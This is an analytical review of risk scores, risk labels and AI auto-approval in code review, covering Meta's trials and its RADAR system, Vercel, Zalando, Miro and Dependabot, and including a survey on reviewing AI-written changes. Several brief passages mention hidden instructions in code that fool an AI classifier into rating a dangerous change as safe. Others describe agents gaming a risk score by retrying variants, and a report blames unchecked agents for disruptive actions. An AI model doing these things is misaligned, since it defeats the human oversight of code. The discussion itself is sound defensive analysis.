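Engineers complained that the extra reviewer often lacked the right background. The existing software had learned to predict who would respond to a change, which favours people who respond quickly. Meta built a replacement that gave more weight to experience with the files and past work with the author. Earlier research gave some support for choosing reviewers this way. In *Exploring the Notion of Risk in Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2022), Kazemi, Lamothe and McIntosh simulated reassigning reviewers on three open-source projects. Sending risky changes to experts greatly improved their measure of safety, though the simulation couldn't show what those experts would have caught.

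Meta's second trial ran for two weeks on 5,372 changes from the riskiest 2.5%. Both groups used the new review process and differed only in how the software chose the reviewer. With the new software, recommended reviewers commented 9.94% more and accepted 7.77% more changes. Viewing time rose 10.79%, but this result is less certain (p = 0.04).

Total comments, abandonment and final risk scores did not differ significantly. Better-matched reviewers took a larger part in the review but did not measurably lower the final score. The paper attributes the continued fall in final scores to the extra reviewers, but the second trial can't show this because every change in it had an extra reviewer.

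### What the trial can't separate

Even if control changes showed no warning, the trial does not show what an explanation contributes, because the extra reviewer alone could account for the extra comments. Meta already had reason to think that naming a reviewer matters. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes how the company began assigning a specific person, without any risk warning, to changes that authors had sent only to a team. This was meant to counter the bystander effect, in which everyone assumes that somebody else will do the review.

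To measure the effect of explanations alone, Meta could give every flagged change the same label, extra reviewer and dialog, but show the reasons for only half of them. Highlights would need a further comparison, because they may help just by changing where people start reading. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites evidence that reviewers pay less attention to the later parts of a change, and identifies file order as a neglected influence on review quality. A third group could therefore see randomly chosen hunks highlighted. If they found as many faults as reviewers who saw the model's highlights, the model's choice of hunks would not have helped.

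Meta randomised changes rather than people, so the same engineers worked on both treatment and control changes. Someone who became more careful after seeing the dialog may have been more careful with control changes too, which would make the measured effects smaller than the real ones.

### A score as both target and measure

The most encouraging result is that 9.56% more changes ended below the high-risk threshold, though Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that this is a model's output and not an observed reduction in harm. The people who wrote the changes also had a reason to lower the score itself, because reworking a change until it dropped below the threshold removed the block and the need for the extra reviewer. When people are rewarded for moving a measure, it can stop tracking what it was meant to measure, a problem often called Goodhart's law.

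A score can fall for several reasons:

- The author fixes a fault.
- The author puts the new code behind a switch, which leaves any fault in place but limits the damage.
- The author rewrites the title or test plan, which the published version of the model reads along with the code.
- The author moves the risky part into another change.
- The score shifts slightly with each new version and happens to cross the threshold.

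Every change entered the trial because its score was high, so random movement in the scores would carry some of them below the threshold. Judging by the p-value, at least a fifth or so of control changes also ended below it. Treated changes went through 4.89% more versions, which gave them more chances to cross. If each new version had the same chance of crossing, the extra versions could explain roughly half of the 9.56% rise.

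Abandonment is a smaller concern. The measure counts only changes that landed, so the share with low scores would rise if authors abandoned their riskiest changes. But the extra abandonment alone could raise that share by only about 1.3%.

Mockus and colleagues had encountered a related problem with Meta's earlier regression, which raised a change's risk score as more reviewers joined and the longer it stayed open, and lowered the score for a longer test plan. The association with test plans came from developers who weren't writing them to get a lower score, and it may not hold once they are.

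Meta could find out what happened in the trial, partly from data it already has. The easiest check would be to run the model on each change's final code with its original title and test plan. If the score went back above the threshold, the wording had lowered it. Engineers who didn't know the scores could also judge whether the first or last version of each change was safer. Finally, Meta could compare treated and control changes that landed with the same score. If the treated ones caused more incidents, authors had learned to lower the score without lowering the risk by as much.

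The most direct evidence would be the number of incidents in each group, including those caused by resubmitted pieces of abandoned changes, but the trial was too small to provide much of it. In the 2023 data that Abreu and colleagues used, about 0.9% of the riskiest 5% of changes caused incidents. At that rate, each group would have about 70 incidents, and the trial could reliably detect only a fall of about 40%. Detecting a fall of 10% would take about 21 times as many changes, or about two years at the trial's pace. That is a fair reason to report other measures first, but a company that flags changes every week could maintain a small control group and keep counting incidents.

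The distinction will matter more if software starts making the edits. Meta wants AI agents to generate changes that reduce risk, instead of only flagging it. An author might try two or three versions of a test plan, but an agent that could see the score could try hundreds and keep the lowest-scoring one.

### An experiment that counted defects

In *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness* (2024), Yu, Cogo and colleagues measured whether reviewers found more faults, which the trial at Meta did not. Their study had far fewer participants and took place outside a working team. They first tried JITLine, a leading just-in-time defect predictor, on two open-source projects. Only 49% of its warnings were right on one project and 30% on the other, and it gave no useful reasons, so they built Gherald, a tool that shows reviewers the history behind a change.

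Gherald gives separate scores for the author, the files and the methods. The author score rises when the person has made few changes to the project, few recently, and few to these files. For a file or method, the score is

risk = log(c + 2) × (b + 1) / (c − b + 1)

where c is the number of past changes and b the number of past bugs, both weighted so that older ones count less. An event from a year ago counts half as much as one from today. For a file with c = 10, raising b from 0 to 4 makes the score about eight times as high. Gherald then divides the average for a change by the highest value in the previous six months, so the percentage on the screen is a comparison with recent changes, and not a probability. Reviewers can also open the underlying counts.

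The participants, recruited from graduate students and online Java forums, each received three small changes to a Java library, ranked them by risk, and then looked for functional defects. Of the 48 people in the final analysis, 26 had access to Gherald and 22 did not.

| Measure | With Gherald | Without | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with the correct risk ranking (0 to 1) | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.012 |
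| Average share of known defects found | 30% | 12% | 0.03 |
| People who found at least one known defect | 13 of 26 | 5 of 22 | not given |
| Average known defects found per hour | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.0503 |

The ranking result follows almost directly from the study's design. Yu and colleagues deliberately chose changes whose Gherald scores matched their actual defect density, so a participant could do well by copying the order on the screen. The defect result is more interesting, because Gherald didn't indicate what the faults were. One was a mistake in handling octal numbers, which a file's history of problems wouldn't reveal. Most likely, people used the scores to decide which changes to examine more closely.

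The evidence is fragile, though. The researchers wanted 106 participants, but only 90 finished, and they excluded 42 of those from the analysis for reasons such as skipping reviews, not understanding the code or taking an unusual amount of time. Excluding that many people after randomisation can make the groups less comparable. The tests also checked only for improvement. A test that also checked for harm would roughly double the p-value for defects found, to about 0.06.

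Like Meta's trial, the experiment compared a combined intervention with none. The Gherald group got scores and the facts behind them, and the control group got neither, so the benefit may have come from the scores alone. The conditions also made warnings unusually likely to help. Two of every three changes contained a known defect, whereas about two in a thousand changes caused an incident at Meta. Participants were looking for faults in a single session averaging about 22 minutes, whereas Google's reviewers saw warnings during ordinary work over many months. None of the scores were misleading, so participants never had to notice and overrule a wrong one.

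## Path rules, risk labels and compatibility scores

Many scores that reviewers see every day are much simpler than Gherald's. A pull request may carry a badge showing "compatibility: 95%" or a label such as "high risk: changes billing code". These scores take little or no computation, and one line is enough to explain each.

### Dependabot's compatibility score

Dependabot is a GitHub tool that keeps a project's third-party libraries up to date. When a library releases a new version, Dependabot opens a pull request in each project that uses it, and the project's automated checks run on the update. Dependabot pools the results into a score:

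compatibility score = updates that passed their project's checks / updates tried

*Leveraging the Crowd for Dependency Management* (Rombaut, Cogo and Hassan, 2024) covers 579,206 of these pull requests, opened between 2017 and 2021, and 618,045 score records. An update counts towards a score only if it moves between the same two versions of the library, in a project whose checks were passing beforehand. The project doesn't have to merge the update. With fewer than five such updates, the badge shows "unknown".

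Dependabot had too few updates to show a score for 83% of the version pairs on record. Active projects got scores more often because they tend to use popular libraries, but the paper is inconsistent about how much more often. One passage puts their share without a score at 43%, and another implies 17%. Scores are scarce partly because Dependabot counts an update from version 2.0.1 to 2.0.4 separately from an update from 2.0.2 to 2.0.4. Pooling all starting versions with the same first number would raise the share of version pairs with enough updates from 17% to 68%, but the score would no longer describe the reviewer's exact update.

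About three-quarters of the available scores were above 90%, so reviewers have to tell safe updates from dangerous ones within a narrow range.

Suppose a reviewer sees a score of 95%. It could come from any of these records:

| Record behind the badge | Score shown | 90% confidence interval for the true pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,900 of 2,000 updates passed | 95% | 94–96% |
| 19 of 20 passed | 95% | 80–99% |
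| 19 of 20 passed, but 12 of the passing projects never test the library | 95% | 59–97% |

In the last row, only eight projects tested anything relevant, and seven of them passed. The badge looks the same in all three cases. Rombaut and colleagues found that for half of the available scores, one end of the 90% interval was more than 15 percentage points from the score. A library with five passes out of five scores higher than one with 99 out of 100, and one of the five may be the reviewer's own project.

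About 11% of the checks in the study couldn't detect an incompatible update because they did unrelated jobs, such as adding a label to the pull request. Updates with only this kind of check passed 94% of the time, compared with 88% for updates with at least one check that tried to build the software. Proper tests also miss many faults. Rombaut and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which projects' tests caught, on average, 47% of the faults that researchers planted in libraries the projects used directly.

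The score also leaves out how the reviewer's own project uses the library. It measures only whether checks passed, so a release containing malicious code could score 100%.

Developers don't seem to rely much on Dependabot's compatibility score. A model that predicted merges from the score alone had an AUC of 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing, while one that used the project's own record of passing and merging earlier Dependabot updates reached 0.76. These results are only weak evidence about whether the score is right, since developers also merge bad updates and reject good ones. They merged 28% of the updates that had failed their checks, perhaps often because they knew the failure was unrelated to the update.

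Rombaut and colleagues recommend showing a confidence interval next to the score. Replacing "95%" with "19 of 20 projects passed" would give reviewers much of the same information as the interval, and most would find it easier to read.

### Vercel's two labels

Dependabot's score covers only library updates. For other changes, several companies now sort pull requests into risk classes and let the lowest class merge without human review. Vercel, which hosts websites, has published the most detail. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes a classifier built on Google's Gemini model. The classifier reads each pull request's code, title and description and labels it HIGH or LOW. It is meant to label changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure as HIGH, and styling, tests, documentation and features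 that are still switched off as LOW.

Two fixed rules override the model's output, which applies in all other cases. A pull request that changes 100 or more files is always labeled HIGH, and a person must always review changes to paths listed in CODEOWNERS, a file that names who has to approve edits to which parts of the code.

Reviewers see the label and a short rationale, such as "CSS-only theme changes". The model has to quote lines from the change before it writes the rationale, and it chooses the label last. Reviewers can check the quotations against the code, but this helps them verify HIGH labels much more than LOW ones, because a quoted line can show that a change touches payments but not that the other 300 lines are harmless. The model also defaults to LOW when it finds no evidence of risk, even though Vercel says it prefers false HIGHs to false LOWs. It labels 93% of data-integrity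 changes and 92% of security changes HIGH, so about one in thirteen of these changes gets a LOW label and can skip review unless a fixed rule stops it.

Engineers can dispute a label by clicking a link marked "Incorrect?". Someone then looks at the case and, if the classifier was wrong, adds it to the examples used to test later versions.

In Vercel's main result, 671 low-risk changes skipped review and none had to be reverted, while two of the 513 low-risk changes that people chose to review were reverted. Phamous and colleagues conclude that skipping review made no measurable difference. The comparison is better than most companies offer, but Vercel did not assign changes to the groups at random, and a change's author may have asked for review when they felt unsure. The numbers are also so small that, if review had no effect, both reverts would still fall in the reviewed group about one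 time in five. Vercel calculates that the true revert rate without review could be as high as 0.6%, about one and a half times the 0.39% in the reviewed group.

The headline figure of 58% doesn't come from the comparison data. There, 57% of *low-risk* changes skipped review, so the share of all changes that skipped it must have been lower. Vercel may have taken the 58% from a later period.

Two other results are more relevant to whether labels help reviewers. The share of reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%, apparently in the phase when engineers could see the labels and rationales but still had to review everything. Reviewers may have used the labels to decide what to look for, or they may have repeated concerns already in the rationales. Vercel doesn't report how many of the concerns were real faults. The only rollback linked to an incident involved a change that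 the classifier had correctly labelled HIGH and that a person had reviewed and approved.

### Zalando's rules from past incidents

*Agentic Engineering at Zalando* (Ocytko, 2026) describes a bot that the online fashion retailer uses to rate each pull request low, medium or high risk. Engineers wrote the bot's rules after analysing what had caused the company's outages. A typo that breaks a configuration file is high risk. In November 2022, a single character brought down Zalando's whole shop, according to its engineering blog. A change that breaks compatibility with older versions is medium risk, because a second person needs to check the business reason for it. A change to only documentation is low risk.

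The bot approves the low-risk changes, which make up 33% of the total, and their authors can then merge them. Ocytko doesn't say whether a conventional program or a language model applies the rules. A conventional program can easily recognise a documentation file, but deciding whether a change breaks compatibility often takes judgement.

A rule based on an incident comes with an unusually good reason. "High risk: a typo in this kind of file took down the shop in 2022" is short and checkable, and it shows the reviewer what to look for. But such rules don't transfer well to other companies. Camunda, which makes software for automating business processes, classes configuration changes as low risk in its *Monorepo DevOps Team Processes* and lets them merge after an AI review alone. Both companies could be right about their own systems, but a third company that copied either list would be guessing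 that it fit.

Ocytko reports that the bot reduced the time from opening to merging by 20–40% "when compared with all PRs". That comparison can't show how much the bot helped. For example, if low-risk changes took six hours before the bot existed and the average change took ten, low-risk changes were already 40% faster. Ocytko gives no figures for reverts or incidents among the approved changes.

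Ocytko cites anecdotal evidence that the bot has also changed how engineers work. They now put compatible changes in one pull request, which the bot approves, and the removal of unused fields in another, which a colleague reviews. Zalando's rule depends on compatibility instead of size, so engineers get the low rating for compatible changes by moving the risky part to a separate pull request, where the reviewer sees it on its own.

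### Letting the model raise a rating but not lower it

Miro, which makes an online whiteboard, reportedly combines fixed rules with a model's judgement in a way that limits the harm the model can do. The description comes second-hand from a consultancy, in VirtusLab's *Code Review & Quality*:

risk = the higher of the path rule's rating and the AI review's rating

A path rule rates a change by the folders it touches, and the model can't lower a high rating set by the rule. This matters because an author could hide an instruction in the code that causes the model to rate a dangerous change as safe. Vercel tests its classifier against such attacks and blocks automatic approval for unknown authors, but if an attack succeeds, a harmful change outside the paths in CODEOWNERS could still get through. Miro keeps unrated changes visible instead of assuming they are safe.

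Using path rules and a model together means more review, because each method adds its own false alarms. If path rules hold back 30% of changes and the model flags 20% of the rest, people have to review 44%. The model also cannot clear a harmless edit in a sensitive folder, because the path rule still holds it back. VirtusLab reports no outcomes for Miro, so outsiders cannot tell whether the extra review is worthwhile.

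Unblocked, which sells an AI code reviewer, applies the same principle to written policies. Every policy that matches a change sets a minimum rating, and the label shows which policy produced it.

### The Claude Code team's limit on human review

In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) writes that the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, aims for the least human review time that doesn't increase reverts or incidents. Automated checks and AI reviewers examine the changes, and a change's risk determines whether a person must also approve it, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026). VirtusLab adds that the AI reviewer takes its instructions from a file on the main branch, the shared version of the code, so a pull request can't edit the instructions used to judge it.

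Reverts and incidents measure harm directly but, as in Meta's trial of risk warnings, incidents are too rare to reveal a problem quickly. A team that lands 1,000 changes a month and has Meta's incident rate of two in a thousand would expect two incidents a month, but by chance alone it would have four or more in about one month out of seven. If cutting review doubled the true rate, the team could easily need several months to notice. Reverts are often more common, so they show a change sooner, but many of them undo harmless mistakes.

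### What other companies have measured

Other companies mostly report speed. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that more than 19% of the customer-service software company's pull requests merge on automatic approval. *Teaching Engineers, Trusting AI* (Deitke, 2026) reports that Duolingo's risk-assessment bot cut the time to merge from 18 hours to 12 without raising defect rates. Stark reports that the median wait for a first approval at the software company Ona fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to under 5 minutes. But Ona changed how it assigned reviewers at the same time, and a bot that approves changes within minutes will shorten the wait whether or not its approvals are good.

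PyTorch, a widely used open-source machine-learning library, now also lets an AI reviewer approve its own maintainers' changes through a system called GreenLight. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes GreenLight as an open-source take on Meta's RADAR system.

The companies reported all these figures themselves, and none comes from a randomised comparison. The shares of changes that skip review also can't be used to rank the companies, because each company defines low risk differently and starts with a different mix of changes.

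### A billing edit and a documentation edit

Suppose a company rates changes in its billing folder high risk, changes in its documentation folder low risk, and everything else medium risk. A developer edits one line in the billing folder, replacing "more than 30 days late" with "30 or more days late", so customers pay a late fee one day sooner. Another developer replaces an old product name on 140 pages of documentation, changing 2,300 lines.

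| Method | Billing edit, 1 line | Documentation edit, 2,300 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | Low | High |
| Path rule | High: "changes billing code" | Low: "changes only documentation" |
| Language model (invented output) | High: "applies the late fee one day earlier" | Low: "replaces a product name" |
| Higher of path rule and model | High | Low |
| Vercel's approach | High: payments | High: 100 or more files |

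Reviewers can misjudge a change's risk if they go by size alone. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* gives the examples of a twelve-line database migration that can lock a table of 50 million rows and a 3,000-line update to generated code that carries almost no risk. But Rewind, which makes backup software, goes too far in claiming that risk has almost nothing to do with line count, since size was one of the stronger predictors in Meta's change-level regression. Size is useful for ranking thousands of changes but is a poor reason to worry about any particular one.

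The path rule and the model give the same result here, but the model's reason is better for the billing reviewer. The reviewer can check "Applies the late fee one day earlier" against the customer contract, while "Changes billing code" is only a reason to be careful.

Slightly changing the examples shows how the two methods differ. The path rule would still rate the billing edit high if it only corrected a spelling mistake in a comment, while a model would probably rate it low. If one of the 2,300 documentation lines told users to delete their backups before upgrading, the path rule would rate the change low, and only a method that reads the text could catch that instruction.

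Now suppose the company moves its date calculations, including the test for late payment, from the billing folder to a shared one. The same one-line edit then gets a medium rating, because the rule covers a folder that no longer contains the code. The model may also miss the risk if the function is now called "is_overdue" and the title is "Fix off-by-one error", because nothing in the change refers to money.

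### Disputing and auditing a label

A path rule gives the same answer every time, and the reason shown for it is the full calculation, as with Google's bug-fix count. An engineer who thinks a rule is wrong can propose an edit, and colleagues can see exactly which past changes the new rule would have treated differently. Path rules are weak on accuracy, as Meta found with its expert-chosen paths. They also go out of date without any sign, although a company could find some stale rules by listing those that have matched nothing for three months.

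A language model may give different labels to the same code on different runs. Suppose it labels a risky change HIGH nine times out of ten. If each new version of the change gets a fresh label and only the latest one counts, an author who pushes three versions has a 27% chance of getting at least one LOW. Vercel pays about $0.054 per assessment and $51 a week, or roughly 940 assessments for a little over 400 pull requests, so the classifier probably runs more than once on many of them. Keeping the highest label would prevent a chance LOW from replacing an earlier HIGH, but the change would stay HIGH even after its author removed the dangerous part. Storing one label for each version of the code would make the labels repeatable but not more accurate.

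Disputes also reveal only some of the errors. Engineers have good reason to click "Incorrect?" when a harmless change is labeled HIGH, because they have to wait for a reviewer. If a risky change is labeled LOW, they can merge it at once and may not know that anything is wrong. A company that corrects its classifier mainly from complaints will therefore tend to make it more lenient. Vercel's voluntary reviews offer some protection, since people still looked at 43% of low-risk changes, but 70% of those reviews contained no comments, and the engineers chose which changes to review. A stronger check would be to send a random sample of automatically approved changes to reviewers who don't know their labels.

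## Meta's use of risk scores to land changes without human review

At Meta, a change can now land without anyone having seen its risk score. Adams and colleagues described RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), the system that makes this possible, in May 2026. By then it had landed 331,720 changes, whereas Vercel's comparison of reviewed and unreviewed changes covered fewer than 1,200. Often there is no reviewer to explain a score to, but other people still depend on RADAR's decisions.

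### RACER's runbooks

Many of RADAR's changes come from RACER, which follows stored task instructions that Meta calls runbooks. In *Autonomous Refactoring for Perfective Maintenance at Scale*, Mockus, Banga and colleagues (2026) counted more than 500 runbooks, each for one kind of job. RACER also searches the codebase and Meta's quality dashboards for problems to work on.

When the paper was written, engineers still had to review RACER's changes before landing them, and faced a "wall of diffs". About 35% of the RACER changes that landed contained no human edits. Each of these took 4% as much engineer time as an ordinary change, compared with 34% for those that engineers edited. Engineers had little hands-on work left to save on an unedited change, but it still had to wait for a reviewer.

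### One change through the layers

Suppose a RACER runbook for removing dead code deletes a 60-line function from a photo service because no other code calls it.

RADAR first checks the runbook. Over the previous 60 days, the runbook must have caused no incidents, had few reverts and few rejections by people, and landed a minimum number of changes. Meta doesn't publish the cut-offs for reverts, rejections or landed changes. The runbook must also be within its daily limit, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes, and must not be on a list of banned runbooks. RADAR excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names so that automation doesn't change Meta's tests without human review.

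Next, fixed rules send a change to a person if it touches open-source code, code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on financial reporting), or anything else that requires extra review.

RADAR then compares the change's Diff Risk Score with a percentile threshold. P5 lets through the 5% of changes with the lowest scores, P20 the lowest 20%, and P50 the lowest half. At the 35th percentile, the deletion would pass if its runbook were on Meta's list of trusted runbooks, which have a P50 threshold. If it came from any other runbook, the threshold would be P20 and the deletion would go to a human reviewer.

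Finally, a language model reads the code. It approves the change only if it can place every edit in a safe category, such as dead-code removal or formatting, and finds no risk signals, such as logic errors, security holes or high complexity. It must also rate its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher, although Adams and colleagues don't report how often the model is right when it gives an 8. An approved change lands after a set period unless a person rejects it first.

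Other sources of changes face different checks:

| Source of the change | Check on the source | Usual score threshold | Language-model review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that makes a fixed, mechanical edit | Engineers approve the program once | None | No |
| Bulk-editing tool that uses AI | Engineers approve its set-up | P20 | Yes |
| RACER runbook | 60-day record | P50 if trusted, otherwise P20 | Yes |
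| Human author | Job role, experience and an on-call team | P5 | Yes |

A human author whose change passes can land it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change also meets stricter criteria, nobody has to review it.

Each organisation within Meta can set its own thresholds. One loosened its threshold for automated changes so far that the score effectively stopped filtering them, which left the decision mainly to the language model.

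It therefore matters whether the layers make independent mistakes. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) raises the question of what independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it. Suppose the risk score and the language model each miss 20% of harmful changes. If their mistakes are unrelated, 4% of harmful changes get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 20% do. The score adds some independent evidence because Meta trained it on real incidents. But Adams and colleagues don't report how many harmful changes each layer stopped that the others would have let through.

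The language model's focus may also matter. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), which tests a newer version of Meta's AI reviewer, notes that current AI review concentrates too much on matters such as style. A human reviewer can make up for this in ordinary review, but there may be no human reviewer after RADAR approves a change.

### The results and the selection problem

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 62% of them. Adams and colleagues report that the changes it landed had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the incident rate of other changes. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance.

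But RADAR deliberately selects safer changes, so its rates should be lower whether or not skipping review does any harm. The 2023 test data that Abreu and colleagues used give a rough idea of how much lower. Their best model captured 88.5% of incidents in the riskier half of changes, which leaves 11.5% in the safer half. For 100,000 changes and 200 incidents, that means:

| | Changes | Incidents | Incident rate |
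|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier half | 50,000 | 177 | 0.354% |
| Safer half | 50,000 | 23 | 0.046% |

The safer half has about one eighth of the riskier half's rate, from selection alone. Both halves had gone through Meta's normal review process.

This is only a guide to RADAR's figures. The changes outside RADAR include many safe ones, such as small edits to excluded code, which should narrow the gap. The safer half's rate is about a quarter of the rate for all changes, compared with an eighth of the riskier half's. But P5 and P20 select a safer group than P50, and the score has probably improved since 2023.

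An eighth is still about six times a fiftieth. RADAR's other checks also select changes, favouring jobs like deleting dead code and excluding runbooks that have recently caused incidents, and this selection could account for the rest of the difference. The one-fiftieth figure is good evidence that RADAR can find changes that rarely cause incidents, but it can't show whether human review would have prevented some of the remaining incidents.

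Another problem is that Adams and colleagues divide by all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it didn't land. If none of those ever landed, they couldn't have caused harm, and the rates for landed changes would be about 1.6 times as high. The incident rate would then be one thirty-first of the normal rate, and the revert rate just over half the normal rate. But people probably landed many of those changes after review, so the true correction should be smaller.

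The best argument for RADAR is the number of incidents rather than the ratio. If other changes cause incidents at Meta's earlier rate of two in a thousand, RADAR's rate implies about 21 incidents among the 331,720 changes it landed. Reading those changes at five minutes each would take about 27,600 hours, or about 1,300 hours per incident prevented, even if reviewers caught the fault behind every incident. Experts also examined the incidents, and a footnote seems to mean they thought human reviewers would not have caught any of them. Their judgment is more direct evidence about review than the ratio, although the paper doesn't describe how they reached it.

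Total incidents can rise even when the rate per change is low. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60% and replace the work* summarises internal Meta data, obtained by Reuters, showing that code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure rose 220% in a year while major technical and security incidents rose 40%. If both figures covered the same code, incidents per change would have fallen by 56%. An internal post blamed unchecked AI agents for "large-scale, disruptive actions", but the article does not link the increase to RADAR.

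Meta could find out what human review adds by running a blind review of a random sample of the changes RADAR approves, the same method that would test Vercel's labels. If RADAR approves 15,000 changes on a busy day, reviewers would read 150 for a 1% sample.

### The looser threshold and the faster landings

During the rollout, Meta relaxed a score threshold from P25 to P50. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes afterward, but they don't give the earlier approval rate, so the size of the gain is unknown.

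They also conclude that safety did not get worse, using revert and incident rates for all 535,290 changes together. Those combined rates could hide a decline in safety. Suppose RADAR reviewed 400,000 changes under the old threshold, which led to 10 incidents, and 135,000 under the new one, which led to 11. The incident rate would have more than tripled, from 0.0025% to 0.0081%, but the combined rate would still be only 0.0039%. Separate figures for changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles would show whether safety got worse.

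The time saving is hard to interpret too. The paper reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. DX's *what are code reviews even for* takes this to mean 3.3 times as fast, which would cut a ten-hour wait to about three hours. If Meta meant that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, the wait would fall to about 2.3 hours. Median review time fell by 35%. Simple changes tend to close faster anyway, and Meta tried to adjust for differences between the groups but didn't publish the full model.

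Engineers learn about one another's code by reviewing it, and they lose some of that learning when changes land without human review. None of these figures include that loss. Adams and colleagues write that, based on their network analysis, the trade-off is favourable for now because RADAR's changes differ from the ones people usually review, but they don't publish the analysis.

### Who needs an explanation

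An author whose change is refused by RADAR mainly needs to know which layer was responsible. If it was a fixed rule, the explanation can be complete, such as "This file is covered by financial-reporting controls." If it was the language model, the explanation can identify a suspected bug for the author to check. A refusal based on the risk score is less informative, and under a P5 threshold it isn't much of a criticism, because a change at the 6th percentile is still safer than 94% of changes. In all three cases the change goes to ordinary human review, so the author loses little.

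Authors may not even be able to work out what to expect from the published thresholds. RADAR's first stage passes 26.31% of human-written changes, which is hard to reconcile with a 5% limit. Many organisations may have chosen looser thresholds, or the pass rate may leave out some of the changes RADAR excludes early.

Someone who can still object before a change lands has a harder task. Spending 30 seconds on each of 15,000 approved changes would take 125 hours a day, so nobody can read an explanation for all of them. A short list of, for example, changes that barely passed a layer or edits unlike any the runbook has made before would be more useful. Adams and colleagues don't report how often anyone objects, and a lack of objections is weak evidence that a change is safe if nobody has looked at it.

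Explanations of individual changes' scores are of little use to the team that sets thresholds. The team needs to know how many changes landed in each range of scores and how many of those caused reverts or incidents. A percentile alone can mislead the team, because P50 fixes the share of changes that qualify without limiting their risk. If every change at Meta became twice as dangerous and the percentiles were recalculated, half would still qualify.

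After an incident, an investigator needs a faithful record of the decision, including the score, the thresholds in force that day, the language model's categories and confidence, and the versions of the runbook and models. Length matters much less here, because an investigator can spend a day on one of 21 incidents. Meta can also act on the findings, since it permanently bans some runbooks that have caused incidents. If the log contains only "approved, confidence 9", the investigator can confirm that RADAR followed its rules but can't tell from it why the language model missed the fault.

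### A track record in place of reasons

The main advantage of RADAR's 60-day rule is that it uses outcomes, so an agent can't improve its record by describing its work more persuasively. The rule also requires very little reading. If a runbook lands 2,000 changes a day, reading a one-minute explanation of each would take 33 hours, while an engineer could check the runbook's record in a few minutes.

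For a busy runbook, a record with no incidents is strong evidence of safety. At Meta's usual incident rate, a runbook that makes 2,000 changes a day would cause about 240 incidents in 60 days, so having none shows that it is much safer than average.

Most runbooks must land far fewer changes. RACER was landing about 3,000 changes a week, and if 500 runbooks shared them equally, each would land about 51 in 60 days. A runbook with the usual incident rate would then have a 90% chance of causing no incidents, and one with five times that rate would still have a 60% chance. Meta's minimum number of landed changes may exclude runbooks like these, but it would have to be about 1,500 for an incident-free record to show, with 95% confidence, that a runbook's incident rate was lower than usual. Reverts and rejections are more common than incidents, so they provide some of the missing evidence.

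A runbook's record may also reflect its reviewers' work. When Mockus and colleagues studied RACER, engineers had edited about two thirds of its changes before landing them. A fault that an engineer fixes during review causes no revert or incident, and it may not count as a rejection either. The runbook can then have a clean record that depends on the reviewers RADAR removes. Counting only changes that landed without edits would be a fairer test.

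A record can also become outdated. Meta designed RACER so that engineers could quickly switch to newer AI models, so a runbook's instructions can stay the same while the model that follows them changes. The runbook's record would then be based on the old model's work. Engineers test runbooks on benchmarks before general release, which offers some protection, but restarting the 60 days after a major model change would be safer, though it would require two months of human review each time.

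A source's track record is therefore a good reason to trust it if it has done the same narrow job thousands of times, but a poor reason if it is a new or rarely used prompt. The reason is strongest for programs that make a fixed edit, because engineers can read the program as well as its record. RADAR still has the language model check every change from RACER, so it doesn't rely on the record alone.

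Explaining individual changes is still useful when one change is unlike the rest. Suppose the 60-line function in the photo service isn't dead, because a job that makes albums every December looks it up by name. If the runbook deletes the function in March, the 60-day record will show no problems, and a history of 5,000 safe deletions gives nobody a reason to object. But an engineer who knew about the December job and saw the explanation "No other code calls this function" could stop the change before it landed.

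## Written reasons for AI-made changes

A written reason such as "No other code calls this function" gives the reviewer something to check about a specific change, whereas a track record describes only the source of changes. Reviewers seem to want such reasons more when an AI wrote the code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests written largely by AI. They asked how likely respondents were to accept eight kinds of revision without further explanation, first from a person and then from an AI, when the revision had passed its automated tests.

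| Kind of change | Likely to accept from a person | Likely to accept from an AI | Rated the AI version lower | Rated it higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% | 96 people | 24 people |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% | 120 | 33 |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% | 81 | 39 |
| Refactor | 52.3% | 19.7% | 146 | 21 |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% | 129 | 23 |
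| Code that runs several tasks at once | 12.1% | 11.3% | 117 | 15 |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% | 95 | 18 |
| Login or other security code | 8.4% | 5.4% | 41 | 11 |

The largest gap was for refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does. Tests cover only part of a program's behaviour, so passing them can't prove that a refactor left that behaviour unchanged. Few respondents would accept unexplained security code from anyone, and 78% gave the person and the AI the same rating.

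The measured gaps are probably larger than the real ones. The AI question always came second and put more emphasis on human explanation, so Rahman and colleagues call the differences upper bounds. The survey also recorded what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do when their queue is full.

Many of these reviewers wanted specific descriptions and evidence, which more text would not necessarily provide. A vague or generic AI-generated description was the most common reason for postponing or skipping an AI-written change, chosen by 65%. Of the 195 substantive answers about how AI had changed respondents' communication with authors, 60% mentioned asking for evidence such as tests, logs or benchmarks, and 38% mentioned missing intent or context. One respondent wanted every AI-written database change to come with the database's plan for running the query, the size of the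 table and a way to undo the change. An AI can produce a polished description of code that nobody has checked, so the description alone is weak evidence of care.

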